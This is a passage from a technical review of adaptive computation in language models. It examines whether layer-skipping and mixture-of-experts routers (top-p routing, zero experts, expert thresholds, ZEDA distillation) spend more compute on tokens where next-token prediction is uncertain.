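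This measure counts any change in rank, whether or not it improves the prediction, and leaves out the effect of missing keys and values on later tokens. Small effects can also accumulate over many layers and tokens. At a 70% budget, LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 42% at a full budget.

Whether a layer is needed also seems to become clearer as the computation proceeds. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of AVERT that decided which layers to skip from a single early hidden state. At similar average depth, the judge rated it lower than standard AVERT at 12 of 13 budgets. Sun and colleagues similarly had poor results when they tried to predict a word's exit layer in advance.

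When Zheng and colleagues fed the same text through a model with AVERT's routers at different budgets, tokens sometimes skipped a layer at the higher budget that they had run at the lower one. In BUDDY, if the scores stay the same, a larger budget adds layers without dropping any. In AVERT, then, two tokens with equal layer counts may have run quite different computations.

Skipping in AVERT also depends on the budget penalty. Without it, next-token training produced almost no skipping, even on easy tokens. The model ran at least 99.6% of its layers at all four budgets tested, including 40%. A count of 20 layers could therefore mean high uncertainty under a tight budget and low uncertainty under a generous one.

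## Mixture-of-experts models with a variable number of experts

In most mixture-of-experts models that vary the number of experts per token, the number depends on the router's scores. These measure how strongly the router favors particular experts, not how uncertain the model is about the next token. Uncertainty in routing may still correlate with uncertainty about the next token, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Most studies have only recorded which kinds of token get more experts, and the closest comparison between the number of experts and per-token loss found that the relation varied with the routing rule.

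### Top-p routing

The usual top-k rule runs the same number of experts for every token. Huang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, replaced it with top-p routing. The router turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, ranks the experts from most to least probable, and runs the smallest number t for which

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₜ ≥ p

Suppose there are four experts and p is 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, only the first expert runs. If they are 0.4, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, the first two run, because their probabilities add up to 0.75.

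Under this rule, a router runs more experts when it spreads its probability more evenly. At p = 0.5, it would run eight of 16 equally likely experts. Since extra experts tend to lower the loss, training could push the router towards running too many. Huang and colleagues therefore added the entropy of the router's probabilities to the training loss, with a weight of 0.0001. This penalty favours fewer experts for every token, whether or not the next token is hard to predict.

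The language model had 24 layers with 16 experts each and used p = 0.4. It averaged 1.76 experts per token across five benchmarks. On a largely overlapping set of benchmarks, it scored 42.3%, compared with 41.6% for a model that always ran two experts.

The title refers to BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model used an average of 1.87 experts per token on BBH and between 1.72 and 1.76 on the other four benchmarks. But the average differed just as much between kinds of text, at 1.73 on books and 1.90 on scientific papers. So BBH's higher count could come from its wording and symbols rather than its difficulty.

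Huang and colleagues also averaged the number of experts used for each common token in a sample of seven million tokens. Only 10 of the 100 tokens with the most experts were complete words, compared with 51 of the 100 with the fewest. The tokens with the most experts included "Tr", "eq", "mu" and "frac", and those with the fewest included "to", "that", "and" and "show". The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, since "tr" could be the start of "tree", "trick" or "trouble".

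That ambiguity would also make the token after "tr" hard to predict, so the expert count and next-token entropy probably agree here. They probably disagree on "frac" and "and". "Frac" looks like part of the LaTeX command for a fraction, which is nearly always followed by an opening brace, while many words can follow "and". Huang and colleagues did not measure next-token entropy, and these few examples can't show how often it agrees with the expert count.

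The number of experts per token also varied by layer, from as many as four in the lowest to as few as one at the top. An average over all layers therefore mostly reflects the lower ones.

### Router uncertainty and next-token uncertainty

The top-p formula contains the router's probabilities for the experts but not the model's probabilities for the next token. The table pairs two invented router distributions with the flat and peaked next-token distributions from the start of the report:

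| Token | Router probabilities | Router entropy | Experts run at p = 0.7 | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.02 bits | 1 | 2 bits |
| B | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.99 bits | 3 | 0.24 bits |

Token A has one clearly best expert, but any of four words could follow it, while token B suits several experts about equally well and has an almost certain next word. Top-p routing runs one expert on A and three on B, even though the next word is much less certain after A. Swapping the two next-token distributions would not change these counts.

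Even the router's own entropy doesn't fully determine how many experts it selects. At p = 0.7, the router selects one expert when its probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 (an entropy of 1.36 bits), but two when they are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 (1 bit).

A correlation with next-token entropy could still emerge in training. The router takes the token's hidden state as input, which contains information about the coming prediction, and its routing may be more uncertain for tokens in unusual contexts. But that correlation has to be measured. Research on Bayesian routers addresses a different question, whether router uncertainty is itself a useful warning signal.

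### When top-p routing settles on one expert

A learned top-p router can also end up running almost the same number of experts for every input. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, trained small models with four experts to reproduce the outputs of a fixed transformer. With p = 0.7, the trained routers ran an average of 1.03 experts per input in one main setting and 1.07 in the other. Every input runs at least one expert, so at most 3% of inputs in the first setting and 7% in the second used more than one, which means the count provides very little information about any input.

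As the training set grew from 8,000 to 800,000 examples, the averages fell from 1.21 to 1.03 in the first setting and from 1.37 to 1.07 in the second. Ghosh and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they mention that the router's probabilities may have become sharper, or that the decrease may come from how the optimisation proceeds.

Sharpening alone can produce this effect. Router probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 select two experts at p = 0.7. Tripling all the scores before the softmax changes the probabilities to about 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01, so only one expert runs. The ranking of the experts and the difficulty of the input have not changed.

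These were single runs on an artificial regression task, and the larger language model from Huang and colleagues did not collapse in this way. But its average expert count fell during training, dropping below two after 60 billion tokens. A count of two could therefore be low early in a model's training and high later.

### Zero experts that compete for slots

With zero experts, a model can keep the top-k rule and still vary its compute. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MoE++*, used them along with two other types of expert that do almost no work. For an input x, the outputs of the three types are

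zero expert: 0

copy expert: x

constant expert: α₁x + α₂v

where v is a learned vector and the weights α₁ and α₂ depend on x. Each token gets two slots per layer. If an ordinary expert takes one slot and a zero expert the other, the token runs one ordinary expert. If a zero expert and a copy expert take the slots, it runs none.

A balancing penalty sets the average. For N ordinary experts and Z of the cheap ones, it aims to give ordinary experts this share of the slots:

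τN / (τN + Z)

In the largest model, N was 16, Z was 4 and τ was 0.75. The target share was therefore 12/16, which corresponds to an average of 1.5 ordinary experts per token.

Jin and colleagues recorded the counts for more than 60,000 tokens and averaged them over all layers. Verbs tended to get the most experts, with 1.77 for "touch", while nouns usually got a moderate number. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because verbs carry rich meanings and combine with nouns into more complex structures. Their explanation is based on the meaning of the current word, and they did not compare the counts with next-token entropy. Under top-p routing, however, the verb "show" was among the tokens with the fewest experts. One word is weak evidence, but the kinds of token that get more experts may well differ between routing rules.

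Their evidence on task difficulty is mixed. They conclude that simpler tasks don't necessarily use fewer ordinary experts, but in their example, ARC-Easy used fewer than the harder ARC-Challenge. They also found that tokens in simpler tasks went to zero experts more often. That doesn't have to reduce the use of ordinary experts, because the zero experts may take slots from copy or constant experts instead. The task comparison covered only one of the model's 24 layers.

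Other models have used the same idea. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) describes two: AdaMoE, which introduced zero experts during fine-tuning, and LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, which used experts that need no computation. Lv and colleagues added zero experts to models that had already finished training.

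### Tokens that get no experts

Kilian and colleagues simplified the method to a single learned score for the zero expert, which does nothing. The router makes M copies of this score, pools them with the scores of the N ordinary experts and picks the k highest. Suppose k is 4, the best ordinary experts have scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and the zero expert has a score of 1.0. The four slots go to two ordinary experts and two copies of the zero expert, so the zero-expert ratio is 1/2. If the zero expert's score were 0.5, three ordinary experts would run.

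The zero score acts as a threshold that the router can set separately for each token. In principle, the router could learn to raise this threshold wherever more computation wouldn't help. Top-p routing has no such score, so it can reduce the number of experts only by concentrating its probabilities on fewer of them.

The number of copies sets the average compute. If ρ is the target share of slots for ordinary experts, then

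M = N(1 − ρ)/ρ

With 64 ordinary experts, a target of one half requires 64 copies and a target of one quarter requires 192. A balancing penalty encourages the router to use all the ordinary experts and copies equally.

Kilian and colleagues trained models on text and images, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. As they increased the share of zero slots, compute became more polarized, with many experts running for some tokens and none for others. In the most extreme configuration, with 12 slots per token and a target average of two ordinary experts, more than 60% of tokens got no ordinary expert.

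A comparison with two simple ways of reaching the same average shows how uneven this is. The last column assumes that the model met its target:

| How the experts are spread | Tokens with none | Average for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Each slot filled independently | 11% | 2.3 |
| Trained model | Over 60% | Over 5 |
| Every token gets all 12 or none | 83% | 12 |

The trained model's allocation of experts was much closer to all-or-nothing than to filling each slot independently, but many tokens must still have received an intermediate number. The all-or-nothing pattern was weaker when the target average was higher, and slightly weaker in the larger model. Tokens that received no experts still went through the attention layers, so they used some compute.

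Kilian and colleagues suggest that polarization comes partly from the routing rule. When the target is low, the zero score has to exceed most of the ordinary scores, and small changes can then move a token from one expert to three. The router may be more stable if it pushes the zero score far above or far below the others. If so, compute could change abruptly where uncertainty changes gradually, and the number of experts would barely reflect differences in uncertainty among tokens that get few experts or among those that get many.

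Image tokens, which made up about three-quarters of all tokens, lost far more compute than text tokens. In the most extreme configuration, ordinary experts filled only 4% of the image tokens' slots, compared with about a fifth of the text tokens' slots. Among text tokens, Kilian and colleagues report that predictable continuations, punctuation and control sequences got less compute than tokens carrying more information. This would fit with compute tracking uncertainty, but they based the finding on maps of individual examples and did not measure entropy or loss.

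The image results need a different explanation. Models of this kind usually predict only text, so they make no next-token prediction at an image token that could be uncertain. Compute spent on an image token can help only with predicting later text. Given a general question, the model spread compute widely over an image, but when asked to outline particular objects, it concentrated compute on the relevant regions. Graves, and later Raposo and colleagues, raised the possibility that a text token may also get extra compute because it helps with later predictions.

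With the average number of ordinary experts fixed at two, training loss kept falling as the share of zero slots grew, but benchmark scores peaked when about half the slots went to ordinary experts. When only a quarter did, scores were worse than with no zero experts. The router may be allocating compute well for predicting the training text while skipping tokens that matter for the benchmark questions.

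Copy experts made the polarization stronger. A copy expert adds the input itself to the output, which dilutes the output of any ordinary experts that run with it, so training favors routing that avoids mixing the two. In some early training runs, the model sent nearly all image tokens to copy experts. Kilian and colleagues suspect that this dilution is why LongCat-Flash used its copy experts only moderately.

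### Experts that choose tokens

In expert choice routing, each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from a batch. If a batch has eight tokens and four experts each pick two, one token could get all four experts and another none, but the average is always one expert per token. Mixture-of-Depths applies the same method to layers.

As in Mixture-of-Depths, this selection needs scores for tokens that the model hasn't written yet. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, therefore gave each expert a fixed threshold. Expert i runs on a token if the token's score for that expert is above cᵢ. During training, the threshold slowly follows the cutoff that expert choice would have used:

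cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001 × (k-th highest score in the batch)

where k is the number of tokens the expert should process. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6, a token with scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 runs the first two experts. Only its own scores matter, and a difficult text can get more compute than an easy one.

The thresholds work much like the biases that LongCat-Flash adds to experts' scores when choosing experts. According to Sun and colleagues, each bias changes by u(1 − fᵢ), where fᵢ is the expert's use relative to its target and u is a step size. An expert at 80% of its target becomes slightly easier to choose. In both systems, a token's expert count depends partly on which experts other tokens used during training.

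Sun and colleagues compared the number of experts each token used with the token's position and loss in two models. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 16 experts to choose from, with a target average of one per token, plus a shared expert that always ran. One model used expert choice over batches of 2,048 tokens, the length of a single training sequence, and the other used thresholds.

| | Expert choice, 2,048-token batches | Thresholds |
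|---|---|---|
| First token | About 10 experts | About 2 experts |
| Later positions | Sharp fall after the first token | Gradual decline |
| As loss increases | Count rises | Fairly flat, highest at middling loss, lower at high loss |

The models also used more experts on early tokens, which have little context and tend to have high loss. A token's position could therefore explain part of the relation between expert count and loss. The first token alone can't explain much, because it is only one token in 2,048.

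The relation also depended on the batch size and the layer. With expert choice, the curve was much flatter for batches of 8,000 tokens than for batches of 2,048. In the threshold model, the curves for different layers crossed. Sun and colleagues call the relation "setup dependent".

Their accounts of individual tokens are also inconsistent. In a maths passage in the main paper, they describe punctuation as getting more compute than common content words, but in the appendix they describe it as getting very little. In both places, they describe numbers as getting a lot.

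A strong relation between compute and loss did not mean better predictions. The model with short-batch expert choice had a validation loss of 2.910, worse than the threshold model's 2.844 and the 2.893 of a model that chose one expert for every token. This was partly because Sun and colleagues trained the short-batch model with expert choice but tested it with thresholds. But its training loss was also higher than with larger batches, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

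### What a peak at middling loss could mean

The threshold model's curve resembles what an ideal allocator might produce if the tokens with the highest loss are mostly unpredictable ones, such as random digits. Most of the reducible uncertainty would then be in tokens with middling loss.

But a router that simply followed entropy could produce the same peak. Suppose it runs one expert at positions with the peaked distribution from the start of the report and three at positions with the flat one. Sorting the tokens by surprisal gives:

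| Surprisal of the actual token | Where it comes from | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 bits | Peaked distribution, likely token | 1 |
| 2 bits | Flat distribution, any token | 3 |
| 6.64 bits | Peaked distribution, unlikely token | 1 |

The number of experts follows entropy perfectly here, but it is highest at moderate loss. The tokens with the highest loss get one expert because the model was confident and an unlikely token came next. In real text, uncertain positions also produce some very high losses, which would weaken this effect.

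Some tokens may also have a high loss because they got too few experts, since Sun and colleagues measured the loss after the experts had run. The curve is therefore compatible with the idea that irreducibly uncertain tokens should get little compute, but it doesn't show that the router can identify those tokens. A more direct test would run one more expert on each token and check whether the router had assigned more experts to the tokens whose loss fell most.

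### Signals added to the router

A designer can avoid relying on the router's scores by setting the number of experts from another signal. Akhavan Aghdam, Jin and Wu (2024), in *DA-MoE*, used attention. They took each token's largest attention weight in every attention head and averaged these weights to get an importance score. With E experts available, the number to run is

K = ⌈importance × E⌉

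where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight experts and an importance of 0.3, the token gets three. Attention reflects how tokens relate to one another, so this count has no built-in link to next-token entropy either.

DA-MoE did better than a Switch Transformer on several language tests. With eight experts, for example, DA-MoE had an accuracy of 64.71% on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, compared with 62.89% for the Switch Transformer. But the Switch Transformer runs one expert per token, while DA-MoE runs at least one and can run more, so the improvement may come from extra compute rather than better allocation.

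Feeding entropy to the router doesn't necessarily make the number of experts vary. In *EntropyMoE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model reads bytes instead of tokens and groups them into patches. A separate model estimates the entropy of each next byte, and the average for a patch, H, is the router's only input. Each expert gets a score of

aᵢH + bᵢ

with a learned slope and constant, and the two experts with the highest scores run. Suppose three experts have scores of 1 + H, 1.5 and 2 − H. The second and third run when H is 0.2, and the first and second when H is 0.9. Entropy determines which experts run, but the number is always two.

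This model spends more compute per byte on uncertain text because uncertain text is divided into shorter patches than predictable text. If 12 predictable bytes form one patch and 12 uncertain bytes form four, the predictable bytes get two expert runs per layer and the uncertain bytes get eight. The patching method creates this relation before the router chooses any experts.

Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary router that read the hidden state, and it sent low- and high-entropy patches to nearly the same mix of experts. The difference between the two mixes was 0.004, on a measure where zero means identical, compared with 0.126 for the entropy router. This suggests a hidden-state router doesn't automatically sort its inputs by next-byte uncertainty. However, all the experts started as copies of one network, so the router initially had little reason to prefer one over another.

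The entropy router lowered the loss from 0.843 to 0.835 bits per byte. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't attribute this gain to matching each patch with its own entropy, partly because they had not completed a test that used only patch length.

*MoxE* (Thiombiano, Hnich and colleagues, 2025) uses the router's entropy to help choose between two types of expert. A small component learns to predict d, the router's uncertainty about a token. A higher d shifts the choice towards the type with the larger memory. If the router otherwise favours both types equally, the odds of choosing that type are exp(2γd) to 1, where γ sets the strength of the shift. With γ = 1 and d = 0.5, the odds are about 2.7 to 1.

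Thiombiano and colleagues describe these as tokens that are difficult to predict, but the entropy in their formula measures uncertainty about which expert to choose, not about the next token. The model also runs two experts for every token, whatever the token's score. The experiments are weak evidence about capable language models, because training used only about five million tokens. The model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, was above 65,000, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 65,000 equally likely tokens.

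## Zero experts added after training: teacher-student gap, entropy and kind of text

The most direct evidence that a mixture-of-experts model can run more experts where it is uncertain comes from Lv and colleagues. Their method, Zero-Expert Self-Distillation Adaptation (ZEDA), adds zero experts to an already trained model. The converted model tended to run more experts on tokens with higher entropy or a larger teacher-student gap, and it ran more on prose than on code or mathematical expressions. The evidence is two scatter plots and a few example responses from one model, so it shows the direction of the relation but not its strength.

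### How ZEDA converts a model

Unlike AdaMoE and LongCat-Flash, ZEDA starts from a finished general-purpose model, which it has to convert without damage. Lv and colleagues tried this on two models:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experts per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Zero experts added per layer | 64 | 32 |
| Slots per token | 8 | 4 |

The router keeps its old parameters for the ordinary experts and gets random new ones for the zero experts, with the same mean and variance as the old. The ordinary experts that still run keep the weights the router gave them. Rescaling those weights to add up to one lowered average accuracy from 73.3% to 71.6%. On five maths benchmarks, the Qwen model averaged 81.0% with zero experts but only 20.7% with copy experts, because the copies changed the size and direction of each layer's output.

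The original model, with its weights frozen, then serves as the teacher in two stages of training:

1. The teacher writes responses to 60,000 prompts (17,000 on maths, 15,000 on coding and 28,000 from general chat). The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token.
2. The student writes its own responses. Training pushes down the one-token estimate of the student's divergence from the teacher.

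In both stages, a balancing loss controls how many slots go to zero experts:

L = α · (N + wZ)/K · [ f_E P_E / N + f_Z P_Z / (wZ) ]

N is the number of ordinary experts, Z the number of zero experts and K the number of slots. Over a batch of tokens, f_E is the average number of slots per token that ordinary experts fill, and P_E is their average share of the routing weight. The zero experts have the corresponding f_Z and P_Z. The constant α sets the strength of the loss, and w sets the target zero-expert ratio:

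wZ / (N + wZ)

With w = 2, the target for Qwen is 128/256, or 50%, and the target for GLM is the same. For Qwen, the whole formula reduces to

L = (α/4) · (f_E P_E + f_Z P_Z)

If ordinary experts fill six of the eight slots and carry three-quarters of the weight, the loss is 1.25α. If they fill half the slots and carry half the weight, it is α, the lowest value possible when their share of the slots equals their share of the weight.

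The formula balances the two groups but lets the router use some ordinary experts more than others, which matters in a model that has already been trained. A standard balancing loss, which pushes every expert towards equal use, cut Qwen's average on the maths benchmarks from 82.8% to 59.5%. Balancing only the two groups kept it at 82.2% with about the same zero-expert ratio, 35%.

### Accuracy with half the experts

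Lv and colleagues also trained a simpler version that ran half the usual number of experts on every token and went through the same two stages. These are averages over 11 benchmarks in maths, coding and instruction following:

| | Qwen accuracy | Qwen zero-expert ratio | GLM accuracy | GLM zero-expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 0% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Half the experts on every token | 73.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% | 50.0% |
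| ZEDA | 74.2% | 51.2% | 71.8% | 53.0% |

Letting the number of experts vary recovered about 60% of the accuracy that uniform halving lost on each model. So ZEDA distributes experts better than a uniform rule does, though the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty guides the distribution. It would be useful to also test reassigning the same compute to tokens at random, as Wu, Heo and Tan did with their looped model. The averages also combine losses and gains. Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding benchmark, fell from 57.1% to 53.2%, while its score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 39.7% to 42.3%.

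Halving the experts made the models only about 1.2 times as fast, because attention and the rest of the network still run in full. The zero-expert ratio is therefore a limited measure of total compute. A Qwen token with a ratio of 1/4 runs three times as many experts as one with a ratio of 3/4, but by Lv and colleagues' formula it takes only about 1.5 times as many operations at position 1,000 and about 1.2 times as many at position 8,000.

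### Which tokens run more experts

For the token analysis, Lv and colleagues took ten prompts from each of the 11 benchmarks and had the converted Qwen model answer them. For every token in the 110 responses, they measured the zero-expert ratio, the student's entropy and the difference between the student's and teacher's log probabilities for that token. They then made scatter plots of the ratio against this difference and against entropy.

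In both plots, tokens with higher values tended to have lower zero-expert ratios, and so used more compute. This emergent relation is what we would want from a model that spends compute where its prediction is uncertain. Qwen has 48 mixture-of-experts layers with eight slots each, or 384 slots per token, so the ratio can vary much more finely than a count of loops.

Compute also varied with the kind of text. Lv and colleagues coloured the tokens of one maths, one coding and one instruction-following response by their ratio. Code fragments and mathematical expressions had clearly higher ratios than ordinary prose, so they got less compute. In maths and coding responses, the ratio tended to rise towards the end, where the model sets out its solution after a long stretch of reasoning. In instruction-following responses, it stayed fairly even. Compute varied little between layers, unlike in Huang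 and colleagues' top-p model.

The average ratio was lower on two benchmarks unlike the training data, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. For Qwen it was 47.2%, compared with 51.2% on the main benchmarks, and for GLM it was 50.0%, compared with 53.0%. The unfamiliar questions may have made the models less certain or widened the gap to the teacher. But answers to these questions probably also contain more prose and less code, which would lower the ratio by itself.

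### Hard problems and easy problems

The difficulty of the whole task made almost no difference. MATH-500 comes with human ratings of difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and AIME 2024 is harder still. The last column converts the ratio into ordinary experts per layer:

| Problems | Accuracy | Zero-expert ratio | Experts run, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.3% | 51.1% | 3.91 |
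| Level 2 | 95.6% | 51.8% | 3.86 |
| Level 3 | 97.1% | 52.2% | 3.82 |
| Level 4 | 94.5% | 52.5% | 3.80 |
| Level 5 | 94.0% | 52.5% | 3.80 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.0% | 52.1% | 3.83 |

If anything, harder MATH-500 problems got slightly less compute per token. The five levels are a weak test, because the model solved nearly all the problems at every level, so level 5 may not have been much harder for it than level 1. AIME 2024 is a better test because accuracy was 15 percentage points lower there than at level 5, and the ratio still hardly changed.

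Hard problems can still get more compute in total, because the ratio is an average per token and an answer with twice as many tokens uses about twice as many expert runs. The average could also stay flat if harder problems need both more uncertain reasoning steps and more formulas, since the extra experts used on the reasoning could offset the smaller number used on the formulas. The balancing loss doesn't force the averages to be equal, at least when a training batch contains several responses, because one response can use more experts and another fewer.

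### Does a large loss keep the experts running?

Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to two competing losses. They argue that a large teacher-student gap means a large imitation loss in both stages of training. Where that loss dominates, the balancing loss has relatively little influence, and the token keeps more of its ordinary experts. The training data carried no general signal of problem difficulty, which would explain why task difficulty had no effect.

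The two losses compete on average. When Lv and colleagues weakened the balancing loss in the first stage by lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, the ratio fell from 51.5% to 44.6% and then to 31.8%, while accuracy rose from 73.3% to 73.6% and then to 74.3%. For individual tokens, though, the explanation relies on the size of the imitation loss, which is the wrong quantity.

On text the teacher wrote, the expected first-stage loss is the teacher's entropy plus the gap D(t‖q), with t for the teacher's distribution and q for the student's. Take two invented tokens. At an open choice, the teacher considers eight words equally likely and the student agrees exactly. At the answer to a sum, the teacher has the peaked distribution from the start of the report (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and the student has the flat one. Suppose one more expert would move the student's probabilities for the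 sum to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and would change nothing at the open choice. In bits:

| | Teacher entropy | Gap, D(t‖q) | First-stage loss | First-stage loss with one more expert | Second-stage loss, D(q‖t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 1.76 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.99 |

The open choice has a larger first-stage loss than the sum, but only the sum benefits from another expert. If the router kept experts wherever that loss was large, it would keep them for the open choice rather than the sum.

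Training adjusts the student according to the slope of the loss, not its size. Xu and colleagues show that the slope of the first-stage divergence with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the sum, this is −0.72 on the correct answer and +0.24 on each of the others, so training strongly pushes the student to change its prediction. For the open choice, every slope is zero. Single training examples still push the student towards whichever word the teacher happened to write, but these pushes cancel over many examples. Training then does nothing to discourage a switch to zero experts, as long as the prediction stays the same without the ordinary experts.

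The second stage scores only the divergence, so the teacher's entropy no longer inflates the expected loss, and the sum rightly comes out ahead. But most of the routing seems to be in place by then. The ratio was 51.5% after a first stage alone and 51.2% after both, and Lv and colleagues suggest that the first stage establishes the routing.

A large second-stage loss can also have a very small slope. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, give the slope for a token v as

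p(v) · [ log (p(v)/q(v)) − D(p‖q) ]

where p is now the student and q the teacher. Suppose there are two options. The teacher gives the right one 90%, but the student gives it only 0.1%. The second-stage loss is 3.3 bits, larger than for the sum. Yet the slope on the right option is only −0.009, because p(v) multiplies everything else, compared with −0.90 under the first-stage loss (both in nats). A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss and almost no pressure to correct it. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. They looked at positions with a large gap and counted those where the student gave a token at least 0.8 less probability than the teacher did. Ordinary distillation of the second-stage kind raised that share from 3.83% to 4.48%.

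The balancing loss isn't a steady push towards zero experts, either. Selection is all or nothing, so training acts on this loss through the routing weights. Moving a little weight from zero experts to ordinary ones changes the loss for Qwen at the rate

(α/4) · (f_E − f_Z)

When ordinary experts fill six of the eight slots, the rate is α, and the loss favours zero experts. At an even split, the rate is zero. At the 51.2% share of zero experts that ZEDA reached on the benchmarks, the rate is about −0.05α, so the loss would slightly favour ordinary experts, although the average share in the training batches may have differed.

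This rate is the same for every token in a batch. It acts much like λ, the penalty on computation in the ideal allocator, except that it adjusts until average use is near the target. Differences between tokens therefore have to come from how much the imitation loss would rise if the token lost an expert. Lv and colleagues' explanation works better in this form. Unlike their version, this one also implies that a token may have a small gap because it runs many experts. If extra experts closed every gap completely, the tokens with the most compute would have no gap. These tokens still tend to have larger gaps, which suggests that the extra experts narrow the gaps without closing them, or don't help much there.

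One could distinguish these possibilities by replacing one of a token's zero experts with an ordinary one and measuring how much closer the prediction comes to the teacher's. Lv and colleagues measured the gap that remained, but not how much replacing an expert changes it.

### What the scatter plots leave open

The paper and its appendices give no correlation coefficient for either plot, and the token analysis covers only the Qwen model. The plots pool all the tokens, so long responses dominate. Of the 110 prompts, 90 came from maths and coding benchmarks, whose responses can run to many thousands of tokens. So the "prose" in this analysis is mostly the model reasoning about maths and code.

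Lv and colleagues measure the gap as a difference between log probabilities, but don't state which they subtracted from which. Their explanation works only if a larger difference means a larger loss in both stages. For a single token, this can't be true of a signed difference, because the first-stage loss falls and the second-stage estimate rises as the student's probability increases. Suppose the teacher gives the token 50%. If the student gives it 25%, the first-stage loss is 2 bits and the second-stage estimate is −1 bit. If the student gives it 90%, the figures are 0.15 bits and +0.85 bits. The full divergence at each position would fit the argument better and would also remove the sampling noise.

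The effects of teacher-student gap, entropy and kind of text are also hard to separate. Lv and colleagues cite a finding that high-entropy tokens tend to have larger gaps, and code tends to have low entropy, so a router that only recognised code could produce all three patterns. Position in the response is another confounder, because Kim and Baek (2026) found in *Explain in Your Own Words* that high-entropy tokens cluster early in a model's reasoning, and ZEDA's ratio rises late in maths and coding responses.

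The way the student learns could also link the teacher-student gap to entropy. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated one-token training of the kind ZEDA uses in its second stage, with 80 options instead of a full vocabulary. The student's top choice changed 7 times on average during training when the teacher's distribution was peaked, and 84 times when it was spread out. So a gap may persist where the teacher's distribution is spread out because the training signal there is noisy, and running more experts wouldn't remove it.

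Entropy and the teacher-student gap differ on enough tokens to separate their effects. Xu and colleagues give examples of tokens with low entropy and a large gap. In one, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters was adding 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4. It had written "19" and put 91% on "0" as the next digit, with an entropy of only 0.40 nats. The correct total is 200, so no next digit could make the answer right. The teacher preferred "6", which gives 196, the sum of the first four numbers, and a model could still add the last 4 from there. A low zero-expert ratio at tokens like this one would mean that the ratio responds to more than entropy. Lv and colleagues could check this by comparing prose tokens that have the same entropy but different gaps.

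Finally, the entropy comes from the model whose compute had been cut, so cause and effect could run in either direction. If removing experts raises entropy, as skipping layers can, the true relation is stronger than it appears. But removing experts might instead make the model's guesses cruder and more confident, which would produce the same pattern even if compute did not track uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in AVERT by measuring entropy with every layer switched on. Lv and colleagues had already run the original model on the same tokens, so they could have plotted its entropy instead.

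### Whether gap or entropy is the better guide

The teacher-student gap and the entropy are useful to an allocator only as predictors of where more compute would help. Experiments in which a stronger model takes over at selected tokens give some evidence about which is the better predictor.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team developed the method in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They compared Qwen2.5-32B, the base model, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the answers, but the trained model supplied the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the two distributions' divergences from their midpoint. On AIME 2024, changing under 4% of the tokens, or about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. When the trained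 model wrote the answers, substituting about 29 tokens per answer from the base model lowered accuracy to 8%, even though most of those tokens looked reasonable. A few positions with large gaps thus accounted for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the models. The experiment didn't compare divergence with entropy.

Peng and colleagues made that comparison. Their student was a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and their teacher a trained model with 4 billion. For each of 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, the student wrote eight answers and the teacher supplied tokens at positions chosen by one of several rules:

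| Rule for calling the teacher | Accuracy | Share of the teacher's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Never (student alone) | 14.38% | 0% |
| High teacher entropy | 37.19% | 49% |
| High student entropy | 50.00% | 77% |
| Large Jensen-Shannon divergence | 60.31% | 99% |
| Always (teacher alone) | 60.63% | 100% |

With the divergence rule, the teacher supplied only 9.23% of the tokens. Peng and colleagues give no exact rate for the two entropy scores. Measuring the gap with KL divergence, in either direction, worked about as well as using Jensen-Shannon divergence.

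Some of this advantage is built into the test. If both models spread their probability evenly over the same eight words, calling the teacher uses up an intervention without changing the expected result. Selecting positions by entropy includes many like this, while selecting by divergence excludes them by definition. The student's entropy still did quite well, and unlike divergence, it can be measured without running the teacher at every position.

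Another difference is that the student in this experiment gets a token from a better model, while ZEDA's student can get an extra expert. In one way the gap should be a better guide for ZEDA, because its teacher is the same model with ordinary experts in all eight slots. Filling an empty slot should therefore usually bring the student closer to the teacher, whereas extra computation would not turn Peng and colleagues' student into its teacher. But ZEDA's training has probably changed the student's weights as well as its routing, and extra experts can't undo the part of the gap caused by the changed weights.

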